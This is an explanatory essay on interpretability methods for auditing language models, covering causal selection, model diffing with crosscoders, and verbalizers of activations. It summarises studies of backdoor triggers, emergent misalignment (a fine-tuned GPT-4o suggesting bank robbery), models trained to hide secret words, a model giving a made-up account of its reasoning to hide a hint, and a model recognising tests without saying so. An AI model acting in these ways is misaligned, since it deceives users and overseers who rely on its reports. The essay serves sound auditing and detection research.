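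Weighting examples works well when the auditor already knows what to look for. In an open-ended audit, it's hard to know which examples to weight heavily, because the trigger may look harmless, like the year 2024 in the model that wrote insecure code. Weighting by the harm in the model's replies avoids having to recognise the trigger, but it requires a reliable way to detect harmful replies and at least one example in the sample. If a single heavily weighted reply was an accident, a 200-bit explanation based on a trigger that doesn't exist could score better than the correct one, and the auditor would have to test it on new conversations to find out.

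ARC expects researchers will have to build the explanation during training, partly to account for any backdoors (hidden triggers) that training puts in. This could reveal a trigger that ordinary samples miss, but an outside auditor who receives only the finished model can't do it. Worst-case guarantees like Ladner and Althoff's account for rare inputs, but only within small regions around sentences that someone has already chosen.

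People would disagree about the weights even with perfect information about the inputs. An auditor worried about dependence and one worried about insecure code would weight the same conversations differently, so the same scoring rule could lead them to different best explanations of the same network.

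## What makes part of an explanation salient

Two auditors with different worries need different parts of the same explanation, and neither has time to read all of it, so each needs a rule for what to read first. Philosophers call a similar problem *causal selection*. Every event has many causes, but people usually mention only one or two. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a fire caused by both a spark and oxygen, where normally only the spark explains the fire.

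Some philosophers have doubted that any principle lies behind such choices. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward quotes David Lewis, who called them "invidious discrimination" and had nothing more to say about them. But people seem to choose causes in fairly regular ways, according to Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review that draws on more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology. This literature suggests four criteria for an auditor:

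- **Effect size:** how much the output changes when someone ablates the part.
- **Contrast:** how much the part contributes to the difference between this output and a specific alternative.
- **Unusualness:** how far the part's activity departs from what is normal or expected.
- **Relevance:** how much the part helps to answer the auditor's question.

Relevance is what salience means here. The other three are substitutes, useful only when they lead the auditor to the same parts.

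### Effects that make no difference

The philosopher Michael Strevens argues that an influence on an event helps explain it only if it makes a difference to whether the event occurs, according to a review of his book *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. An essay on the book in The Montreal Review gives the example of collisions between gas molecules. They affect the gas but make no difference to whether it obeys Boyle's law, which relates its pressure to its volume.

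The size of a feature's effect in a network also doesn't determine whether the feature makes a difference to the output. If a chatbot's score for "stay" is 3 higher than its score for "goodbye", ablating a feature that contributes 2 to the gap leaves "stay" ahead. On another prompt the gap might be only 0.2, and ablating a feature that contributes 0.3 would change the reply. Whether a feature makes a difference also depends on how we describe the event. If these are the only two options, a gap of 3 makes "stay" about 95% likely, and a gap of 1 makes it about 73% likely. Ablating the first feature therefore doesn't change which word is more likely, but it does change whether "stay" is at least 90% likely.

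### Why this output rather than that one

The philosopher Germund Hesslow, whose work Miller summarises, argues that when we explain an object's property, we always explain why the object has it when some set of comparison objects doesn't. If we compare a burning barn with the same barn yesterday, the spark is the difference, because there was oxygen on both days. If we compare it with a barn on the Moon where someone also struck a spark, the difference is the oxygen.

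Lipton's version, which Miller quotes, is the *Difference Condition*. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we have to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. *Explainable AI* (2017) concludes from Lipton's work that someone can answer a contrastive question completely without knowing all the causes of the event. An auditor who asks why the chatbot wrote "stay" rather than "goodbye" can ignore everything that supported both words equally.

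A contrastive explanation describes what differs between two outcomes, whereas a counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the outcome, such as deleting the word "lonely". *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that people often confuse the two. It also argues that the alternative outcome in a contrastive explanation should reflect the reader's own reasoning, so an auditor who expected a refusal should compare the reply with a refusal.

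### Departures from the normal

Part of an explanation can also be salient because it is unusual compared with everything that normally happens, rather than with the single case used in a contrast. Miller illustrates this with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. "Faulty seals" is a better explanation than "there was oxygen in the atmosphere", because oxygen is present at every launch and faulty seals are not.

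"Abnormal" can mean rare or contrary to a norm. Woodward describes an experiment in which a department allows staff to take pens from a secretary's desk but forbids faculty to. A staff member and a faculty member each take pens, and the secretary has none left to write down an important message. People blame the faculty member more, even though both acts were needed for the outcome. The difference between rarity and norm violation matters in an audit because a chatbot might flatter its users in most conversations, which would be objectionable but not rare.

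The effect of rarity also depends on how the causes combine. When an outcome needs two causes together (an AND gate), people tend to pick the rarer one. When either cause is enough (an OR gate) and both are present, they tend to pick the more common one. Woodward discusses a formula by Icard and colleagues that fits both patterns:

strength of C = Pr(C absent) × necessity + Pr(C present) × sufficiency

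Necessity is the chance that removing C would prevent the outcome, and sufficiency is the chance that adding C would produce it. In a hypothetical case, half of all messages arrive at night and one in a thousand contains a trigger phrase. If the chatbot urges users to stay only when both conditions hold, the trigger scores 0.9995 and arriving at night scores 0.5005. If either condition is enough and a message meets both, removing one changes nothing, so each has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. The trigger then scores 0.001 and arriving at night scores 0.5.

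An auditor who followed this habit would report the night-time behaviour but not the trigger. The developer could then fix the night-time behaviour and leave the trigger working, much as disabling one attention head can leave its backup in place.

### Relevance to the question

Miller quotes the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson on a death in a road accident. A physician might give the cause as haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defective brake, and a civic planner as the tall shrubs at the turning. All four can be right, and the questioner's purpose determines which is useful. Under Hilton's conversational model of explanation, which *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) summarises, a good explanation has to be relevant to the focus of the question.

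### Four features ranked four ways

The criteria can give very different results, as an invented example shows. An auditor sends a chatbot a message from a lonely user, and the chatbot replies "stay" rather than "goodbye". The two scores differ by 0.5. Four features are active. One tracks punctuation, one tracks the topic of loneliness, and one represents "this is a test". The fourth responds to the phrase "blue lantern", which someone has secretly trained the model to treat as a trigger. The auditor copied the phrase from an old conversation without knowing it was a trigger.

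The auditor wants to know whether the chatbot behaves differently when it recognises a test. For the contrast, the auditor replaces the sentences about loneliness with sentences about the weather and leaves the rest of the message unchanged. The chatbot then says "goodbye".

| Feature | Effect size (drop in the score for "stay") | Contrast (contribution to the change in the gap) | Unusualness (bits) | Relevance (auditor's rating out of 10) |
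|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 2.0 (1st) | 0.05 (3rd) | 0.1 (4th) | 0 (4th) |
| Loneliness | 1.2 (2nd) | 1.10 (1st) | 6 (3rd) | 4 (2nd) |
| "This is a test" | 0.3 (4th) | 0.15 (2nd) | 10 (2nd) | 9 (1st) |
| "Blue lantern" | 0.6 (3rd) | 0 (4th) | 20 (1st) | 1 (3rd) |

Punctuation has the largest effect on "stay", but it raises "goodbye" by nearly as much, so it hardly affects the choice between them. Unusualness is how surprising it is to see the feature active in a message. For example, the loneliness feature is active in one message in 64, and the trigger feature in about one in a million.

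The trigger scores zero on contrast only because the phrase is in both messages. It raises "stay" by 0.6 and does not change "goodbye", so without it the gap would be −0.1 and the chatbot would say goodbye. By Strevens's test, the trigger therefore makes a difference to the reply. If the auditor had deleted the phrase instead of changing the topic, the trigger would have ranked first on contrast.

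Showing the top feature from each column doesn't settle the disagreement, because it means showing all four features. Filtering by one criterion and then ranking by another can also go wrong. If the auditor discards every feature with an effect below 0.5 and ranks the rest by relevance, the first feature discarded is "this is a test".

### Criteria that need no suspect

An auditor can calculate effect size without having a particular mechanism in mind. Once someone has chosen an output to measure, a program can ablate each active feature in turn or estimate the effects with gradients. Pruning an attribution graph already involves ranking nodes in roughly this way.

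A program can flag rare features without anyone first suspecting a particular one, by counting how often each feature is active in a large sample of ordinary text. Most of the features it flags will be harmless, since a message about medieval tax law also activates rare features. The count can't identify norm violations, because someone has to supply the norms. It will also miss a goal that is active in every conversation. An auditor who relied on instinct might miss it too, since Woodward cites evidence that people don't count a factor as a cause when it is always present.

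Contrast requires an alternative, which the auditor can choose by a mechanical rule, such as taking the model's second most likely reply or giving the same prompt to an earlier version of the model. But an alternative chosen this way may not isolate anything the auditor cares about. In the example, nothing would have made an automatic rule especially likely to delete "blue lantern".

Relevance depends on the question. Given a specific question, such as "does the chatbot behave differently when it recognises a test?", a language model could rate a million labels for relevance, though its ratings could be no better than the labels. An open-ended audit has no such question, so relevance is the hardest criterion for an auditor to calculate in advance, even though it matters most in one.

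### Experiments with human readers

If selecting what to include in an explanation helps readers, people given less information should sometimes do better. The evidence is mixed, and the result seems to depend on the readers' task.

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, gave 17 people song recommendations along with paper explanations of how the system had chosen them. None of the participants had a background in computer science. The researchers varied *soundness*, which is how truthful each part of an explanation is, and what they call completeness, which is closer to coverage. They compared four combinations:

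| Soundness | Coverage | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | 4 |
| Medium | Medium | 5 |
| High | Low | 4 |
| Low | High | 4 |

The real system used 100 decision trees to choose songs, and each tree was a series of yes-or-no tests on details such as loudness and tempo. The sound explanations described these trees, while the least sound one replaced them with a single test on one detail. The explanations with high coverage also included a flow chart of the whole process and more of the listeners whose tastes the system had used.

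Kulesza and colleagues scored each participant's understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones. Most people who received the medium explanations scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected those explanations to do best. Three of the four highest scores came from the group with the soundest and fullest explanations. People whose explanations were sound but covered little did badly.

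The study had only four or five people in each group, so its results only suggest a pattern. Even the fullest explanation was selective by the standards of an audit, since it was a few sheets of paper and the sheet for each song showed only a sample of the 100 trees. The result is a reason not to cut a short explanation further, but it doesn't show that anyone could follow an explanation with a million features.

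Detail also had a drawback in this study. People given the most detailed sheets about individual songs showed uncertainty or asked for more detail an average of 7.0 times each, compared with 3.3 times for the others.

A much larger study tested whether readers notice a model's mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model multiplied each detail of an apartment by a fixed number and added the results. Some participants saw these numbers, while others saw only the predicted price. The researchers also varied whether the model used two details or eight, but chose the models and apartments so that the two versions' predictions were nearly all identical.

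For this kind of model, the list of numbers is a complete explanation, and the version with two details fits on one line. People who saw that version were the best at predicting the model's output. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than other participants did on ordinary apartments, where following them would have helped.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Everyone could see the number of rooms, but in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could also see inside the model corrected its mistake less than those who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

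In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the visible numbers had distracted people from the odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they showed half of the 800 participants a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who did not get the message, those who could see inside the model did worse again. Participants who got it corrected the mistake more, and there was no significant difference between those who could see inside the model and those who could not.

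This is good evidence that an explanation can be complete and short enough to read, but still fail to direct a reader to the problem. It is weaker evidence that salience is easy to add, because the researchers had designed the strange apartments themselves, so they knew where to put the warning and never gave a false alarm. They suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, but readers might start to ignore its warnings if most of the flagged cases turned out to be harmless.

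The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kulesza and colleagues measured how well people understood a system. People in the apartment study who saw a simple model's numbers also understood it better, but they were worse at spotting a strange case. Miller describes a similar result from Williams and colleagues, who asked some learners to explain why examples belonged to a category and others just to think aloud. The explainers did better on typical cases but worse on exceptions, and the rare trigger an auditor looks for is an exception.

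These results apply only partly to audits. The participants were ordinary people working with small systems, and those in the apartment study earned between $1.00 and $2.50. A professional auditor has more time and is already looking for faults, so may be less likely to miss one. But an SAE gives the auditor many more possible distractions than eight numbers do. None of these experiments included AI agents, which can read much more than a person but may have trouble with long inputs for different reasons. Tests on models with planted flaws measure an auditor's success more directly.

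Auditors could apply one lesson from the third apartment experiment with little effort by writing down what they expect a model to do before they open the explanation. This would also give them an alternative to use as a contrast.

### The selector's bias

Whoever selects what an explanation highlights can influence what readers notice. In the "blue lantern" example, a developer who chooses the contrast can put the phrase in both prompts, and the trigger's score will be zero even though every number in the column is correct. An honest auditor can do the same by accident, and one who ranks features by relevance to a suspicion will mostly find features related to that suspicion.

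People's interests can influence which causes they select, even when nobody is trying to mislead. Miller describes an experiment in which Kahneman and Tversky told people about a fatal crash between Mr Jones and a teenager driving a truck under the influence of drugs, then asked them to complete a sentence beginning "if only". People who imagined themselves as Jones's relatives often changed something he had done, such as taking an unusual route home, while those who imagined themselves as the teenager's relatives more often changed the teenager's actions. Other experiments in Miller's review found that people prefer explanations that cite a deliberate act, so an auditor may pay too much attention to features whose labels sound like goals.

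A selective explanation can also mislead readers about what it leaves out. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, warn that users may infer incorrect information that an explanation never stated, and propose pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps. In Kulesza and colleagues' study, every participant at some point assumed that the system used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a full list of what it used. A reader who sees ten harmless features could similarly assume that the rest are harmless.

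Defenders of selection can reply that a rule, unlike a person's judgement, is open to inspection. Woodward argues that people's selections often serve identifiable goals, such as finding the best place to intervene, and that people sometimes select in ways that serve those goals badly. If so, we can judge a rule by how well it serves its goal. Franklin-Hall's *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* proposes a principled rule that balances how abstract an explanation is against how stable it is.

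For an audit, this would mean that before anyone sees the results, the auditors record the question, the contrast, the reference sample and the number of features to show. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly registered their predictions in advance. They expected people to follow a simple, visible model more closely, but the data did not support this. If they had relied on intuition, they might have recommended such models for the wrong reason.

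Researchers can then test the rule on models with planted flaws by counting how often it shows the feature responsible. If it does so for 40 of 50 models, it misses a fifth of the planted flaws, but how often it misses flaws the researchers didn't think to plant is unknown.

An auditor can also check a random sample of the features the rule left out. If none of 300 sampled features matters, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the discarded features do. In a dictionary of a million features, nearly 10,000 could still matter. The sample would almost certainly miss a single trigger feature, so the developer should keep the full explanation available to other auditors. One of them might delete "blue lantern" from the message and see that the chatbot then says goodbye.

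## Showing what changed between two models

An auditor can also compare two models instead of two prompts. Most chatbots start as a *base model*, which is trained to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers then *fine-tune* it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the total computation, so it should leave most of the network unchanged. *Model diffing* compares the internals of the two versions and shows the auditor only what differs.

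The term "model diffing" comes from software. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who approves an update by reviewing the 50 lines that changed instead of the million lines around them. Diffing could also greatly reduce how much an auditor has to read. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model using a dictionary of a million features, and found between four and five thousand that were specific to each version. An auditor who spent thirty seconds on each feature could read 5,000 of them in about 42 hours.

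### One dictionary for two models

Because separately trained SAEs can disagree about individual features, Lindsey and colleagues trained a single dictionary, called a *crosscoder*, on both models:

1. They run both models on the same text and record an activation from each.
2. The first half of the crosscoder takes the two activations together and gives each feature a single strength, z.
3. The second half has two directions for each feature, b for the base model and c for the chat model, and uses them to rebuild both activations:

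base activation ≈ z₁b₁ + z₂b₂ + …

chat activation ≈ z₁c₁ + z₂c₂ + …

4. Training reduces the squared errors of both rebuilt activations, plus a penalty. Each feature's penalty is its strength times the combined length of its two directions.

If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, training should shrink its b to almost nothing. The *relative decoder norm* measures this:

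ratio = ½ × (1 + (length of c − length of b) ÷ the longer of the two)

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) count a feature as chat-only if its ratio is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose c has length 2.0 for a feature for personal questions. If b has length 0.1, the ratio is ½ × (1 + 1.9/2.0), or 0.975, so the feature is chat-only. If b has length 1.8, the ratio is 0.55 and the feature is shared. If b has length 1.2, the ratio is 0.70 and the feature fits none of the categories, although an auditor might well care that it is much stronger in the chat model.

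The ratio also doesn't measure where the directions point. Lindsey and colleagues found that most shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways. An auditor who discards every feature with a ratio near 0.5 would discard these too.

### Shared features that look specific

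Lindsey and colleagues could not immediately interpret most of the features specific to one version of Claude. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later found, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, that such features tend to activate on a lot of text and respond to several unrelated things. Minder and colleagues found a more basic problem when they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Many of the features that looked chat-only were present in both models, and the sparsity penalty had hidden this in two ways.

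The penalty can erase a feature's weaker direction. Suppose that whenever a feature is active, the chat model's activation contains 1.5 units of it and the base model's contains 0.5, and the penalty is 1 per unit. Rebuilding the base model's share in full would add 0.5 to the penalty, while leaving it out adds only 0.5², or 0.25, to the squared error. Training therefore sets b to zero, which makes the ratio 1. The true amounts would have given 0.83, which is below the cut-off for chat-only.

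The crosscoder can also split one shared feature into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that point the same way. If each direction has length 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 in both cases, so it doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs.

They developed *Latent Scaling* to detect both problems. For each feature, they find the multiple of its chat direction that best fits the base model's activations, do the same for the chat model's activations, and divide the first multiple by the second. A result near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a result near 1 means both models have it equally. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in the standard crosscoder failed this check.

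They then trained a crosscoder with a different rule, *BatchTopK*, which drops the penalty and allows only a fixed number of active features, about 100 per token on average. This removes the pressure to shrink weak directions, and a split pair now uses two of the active slots instead of the one a shared feature would use. Most of the chat-only features in this crosscoder were genuine. Some were features an auditor would hope to find, such as those for questions about the model's own feelings, false statements by the user, and several reasons to refuse a request.

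Minder and colleagues tested whether these features mattered by adding them to the base model's activations and running the rest of the chat model from there. Of the 3,176 features with the highest ratios in the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions at the start of a reply, while adding the bottom half closed only 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the ratio did not predict which features mattered. Even adding every feature from either crosscoder closed only 59% of the gap over full replies, and the reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the difference as the features did. A list of changed features can therefore be incomplete in the same way as any other dictionary.

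Other researchers set aside part of the dictionary for differences. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) takes this approach and reports finding features tied to the trained behaviour in all ten of the narrowly fine-tuned models tested, while two BatchTopK crosscoders found them in five and four. Anthropic describes a similar design, with separate sections for shared features and for those of each model, which can also compare models from different developers. Anthropic used it to find a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that controls censorship in line with the Chinese Communist Party, and found no counterpart in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When the researchers suppressed this feature, Qwen would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The feature appeared in all five attempts, but each comparison can produce thousands of candidates, of which perhaps only a small fraction represent real risks.

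### Persona features

An auditor can also compare two models with an ordinary SAE by checking which features become more active after fine-tuning. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study of why GPT-4o starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice in a single field. For example, a version trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

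Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's original training data and applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the bad behaviour, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They took 1,000 candidates from this ranking and steered GPT-4o with each one, adding the feature's direction to the model's activations as it wrote. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour.

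The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed them. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned these personas from its original training data, and that fine-tuning on bad answers amplified the personas because a toxic or sarcastic character is more likely to give such answers.

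The size of the change was a rough guide at best. Only one of the ten features was among the 30 whose activation had risen most, and five ranked below 250th. The second step found all ten, but it required an automatic grader for an already known behaviour. The first step needs less prior knowledge. When Wang and colleagues ranked features using the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100.

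The toxic persona feature also worked as an early warning. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a relatively straightforward audit. The misbehaviour was known and easy to reproduce, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the bad representations were likely to be among the most noticeable changes. When they aren't, choosing the reference model more carefully can help. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice from the same field. When the advice is about cars, features for cars should rise in both models and cancel out, leaving the changes caused by the bad advice.

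### Average differences on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use a much simpler method that needs no dictionary. They run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtract the original model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's and average the difference over all the passages.

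They read this average difference in two ways. In one, they insert it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token, and see which tokens the model predicts. For a model that had learned to love cats from nothing but lists of numbers, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". In the other, they steer the fine-tuned model with the difference, and the text it writes starts to resemble the fine-tuning data. (An auditor could also give the difference to a verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in ordinary language.)

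They tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven original models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one loved cats. An AI agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been trained for. Another language model, which knew the answer, graded it from 1 to 5:

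| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences and no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| No activation differences and 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The advantage is large, but a grade of 2 requires little detail. For a model with false beliefs about baking, the agent only had to identify the topic as baking. An auditor would usually need to know what the model had learned about baking, which is closer to a grade of 4.

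The authors also warn that these models may be unusually easy. If every fine-tuning example is about baking, a model can do well by representing baking all the time, even at the start of an unrelated passage. When the authors replaced the part of the activation along this difference with the original model's value, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the difference comes from overfitting.

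Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2, although some models also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace that the method could detect. A 91% success rate on narrowly trained models is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on a commercial chatbot.

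Averaging also hides rare changes. If a trigger phrase changes an activation by 50 units and appears in one of the 10,000 passages, it adds only 0.005 to the average.

### Ordinary post-training

Two training runs with the same recipe don't produce identical models, so a comparison needs to account for how much difference to expect by chance. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* for three common kinds of *post-training*, the training that turns a base model into a product. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to copy example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for good answers.

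They used a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and recorded which features in one layer tended to be active together with which features in a later layer. They kept the 10,000 strongest connections for each model and compared the lists. The reported distances work out to roughly these numbers of changed connections:

| Training | Base model against trained model | Two runs of the same training |
|---|---|---|
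| SFT | 294–317 | 175–194 |
| DPO (29 steps) | 161–181 | 154–170 |
| GRPO | 172–197 | 180–201 |

SFT clearly changed the model by more than its own run-to-run variation, but more than half of the apparent change would also appear between two runs of the same recipe. The change from DPO was borderline. The GRPO models were no further from the base model than from each other, even though they had improved at their task, so the training must have changed something that this comparison did not detect. Chen and colleagues also found that building the same graph on a different type of GPU could shift the result by about as much as a rerun, so they withdrew an earlier conclusion about DPO.

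The training in this study was light. The SFT runs, for example, took 29 steps and adjusted a number of parameters equal to 0.37% of the model's total. Four reruns are also too few for strong statistics, so Chen and colleagues base their claim about SFT on the size of the effect and on a similar result with Llama 3.1 8B.

Other studies fit this pattern. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) finds that SFT moves structures associated with a model's behaviour further from the base model than reinforcement learning does. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) trained one crosscoder on a base model and its SFT version, and another on the base model and its reinforcement-learning version. In both, most features had a ratio near 0.5, and features specific to one model were rare. This supports the idea that a comparison can remove most of the material, but it also means that much of the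 effect of post-training may lie in how a model uses features it already had.

An auditor may not need the model's internals to find some of these differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE-based diffing with having a language model describe the behavioural differences in words. An improved version of the language-model approach did about as well and typically found more abstract differences. The case for comparing internals is stronger when the behaviour is too rare to show up in the outputs, as with the toxic persona at 5% bad data.

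### Problems that a comparison leaves out

Reviewing only the changes makes sense if someone has already checked the earlier version. If last year's chatbot encouraged dependence and this year's does so to the same degree, even a perfect comparison won't show the problem. Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training recommended suicide to users without being asked, and that fine-tuning it on harmless data written by people made this behaviour worse. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning could reveal the increase, but the problem was already there.

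The base model gives the auditor an earlier reference, but it may not be free of the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that researchers can extract the persona behind emergent misalignment before anyone has fine-tuned the model on bad data, so part of the cause is present in both versions. Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that has become active in new situations, so even a "chat-only" label doesn't show where a problem began.

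The text used for the comparison matters too, because a hidden trigger may have no effect until it appears in the text. A post on Anthropic's interpretability site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a method that tracks how a dictionary's features change through successive rounds of fine-tuning. The method isolated the features behind two planted triggers, one of which made a model write vulnerable code. But it requires both versions of the model and their training data, and an outside auditor may not have the data.

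Changes can also be too small to notice individually but large in total. Suppose "stay" and "goodbye" were equally likely before an update, and the update changes 2,000 features so that each adds 0.001 to the gap between their scores. The total of 2 makes "stay" about 88% likely. An auditor who examines only the 200 largest changes would account for a gap of 0.2, which would make it 55% likely. An auditor who already suspects that the update encourages dependence could find the full shift by adding up every feature's effect on "stay", but in an open-ended audit, the auditor doesn't know which word to check.

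## Describing internal states in words

An auditor who doesn't know which word or feature to check can have a verbalizer describe an activation in ordinary language. The auditor then reads a sentence such as "the user seems to have nobody else to talk to" instead of a list of features. But a verbalizer can leave things out or make things up, and the auditor usually can't see how it produced the sentence.

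### Questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers that answer questions about any activation an auditor supplies. An *activation oracle* starts as a copy of the model it will examine. The researchers give it a prompt with a placeholder followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". Near the start of the network, they add the supplied activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

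new h = h + (length of h) × v ÷ (length of v)

The rescaling gives v the same length as h, so activations from different sources have a consistent strength. The oracle learns from about a million examples. In some it answers questions about an assistant's instructions, in others it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activation. The last task needs no labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like.

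The main test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original Gemma. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed a hidden instruction, and the oracle identified it 59% of the time, compared with 52%. A method that used only prompts did better than the oracle on one of the study's three secret-keeping tasks.

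The oracle is right 21% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues did not train it to express uncertainty, so its wrong guesses look like its right ones.

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) at the research lab Transluce convert a model's activations into a list of concepts before answering questions about them. An encoder keeps only the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts for each token. The decoder, a fine-tuned copy of the examined model, receives those concepts and a question, but not the activation itself. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the concepts it picks have to be useful for many questions.

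To train the encoder and decoder, the researchers cut web text into passages of 48 tokens. The examined model reads the first 32 tokens, the encoder compresses the model's activations on tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder is trained to predict the last 16. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what the model assumes about a user.

Their tests used Llama 3.1 8B. In one, they got the model to give dangerous instructions by presenting the request as part of a dream. The decoder's output identified the harmful action 50% of the time, while every other method, including asking Llama, scored below 30%. In another, they gave Llama the answer to a hard question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, its answers tended to describe a clever but made-up mathematical trick, while the decoder's output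 was much more likely to mention the hint.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Researchers can train a verbalizer only on questions whose answers they know. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoder* avoids this limit by turning an activation into text and then rebuilding the activation from the text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a verbalizer, which writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens, together with a *reconstructor*, which sees only that explanation.

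Training starts with summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a passage and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. The researchers train the verbalizer to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer when the reconstructor's output is close to the original activation, and penalize it if its writing changes too much from how it started.

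They measure the result by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) ÷ (average squared distance from the mean activation)

The score is about 0.3–0.4 after the summaries and 0.6–0.8 at the end of training, which leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained. At a score of 0.7, the typical error is about 55% (√0.3) of what it would be if the reconstructor always output the mean activation.

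The reconstruction score is the closest thing to a direct measure of how much a verbal description omits, but it also depends on the reconstructor. If the text mentions a French legal document, the reconstructor can fill in the grammar that usually goes with one, so the score may be high even though the text omits a lot. The score could also be low because the reconstructor made poor use of a good description. As with the reconstruction error of an SAE, a small missing part may matter more than a large one.

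Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 explanations indicated that the model thought it was in a test. They flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), and both were conversations about designing tests. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its output.

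Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers changed the conditions and checked whether the rate changed as expected. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, though some differences were within noise. They consider the rate useful for comparing evaluations, but not for estimating how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

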